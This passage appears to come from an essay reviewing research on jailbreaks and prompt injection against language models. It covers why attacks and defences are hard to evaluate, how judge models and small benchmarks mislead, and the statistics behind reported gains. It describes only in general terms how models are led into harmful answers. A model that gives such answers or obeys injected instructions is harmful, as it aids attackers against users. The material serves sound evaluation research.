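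The problem is harder to solve for language models than for image models, partly because software is worse at finding the strongest attacks on them. Software can calculate which small changes to an image will do the most damage, but text can't be adjusted as smoothly, and human experts still find many of the best attacks. Defenders therefore can't rely on software to generate the worst cases for training and testing. Some image defences also come with mathematical guarantees, which existing language model defences lack.

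Researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. A defence that works much like the judge can also score well just because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

*Position* checks six research areas against seven such difficulties. Jailbreaks and prompt injection each face six, while membership inference (working out whether a particular item was in the training data) faces three. These counts are the judgements of four experienced researchers rather than measurements.

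Rando and co-authors also consider opposing views. One is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, so researchers should expect more difficulty. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never give certain answers, whatever the context. They reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, including as a series of harmless-looking questions.

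The audit supports the claim in *Position* that no clear standard exists for which attacks count as new. It had to rely on what authors claimed, and even with a written list of types, its two experts chose different ones for 30% of the attacks they both checked. But the audit can't test the prediction of a wasted decade because it contains no data on whether defences have improved. The number of new attacks could keep rising whether or not models were becoming safer.

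Other work supports the claim about evaluation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across versions of an attack instead of a single figure. It also notes earlier findings that success rates depend on model size, the attacker's budget and other settings. *Chasing Shadows* found with GPT-3.5 Turbo that the choice of model version can matter as much.

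Chance alone could account for many of the small gains that Rando criticises. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and another on 55. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gain. A gain of that size would need roughly 770 requests per attack to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce that number, but JailbreakBench, a common benchmark, has only 100.

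*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes studying narrow, well-defined parts of the problem alongside the larger one. *Position* recommends something similar for papers that aim to advance scientific understanding. Papers that aim to expose real dangers can still be valuable without a precise definition of harm, but each paper should state which aim it has. This advice allows for more incremental work than Rando's post does, because a small, properly measured improvement on a clearly defined problem can still be progress.
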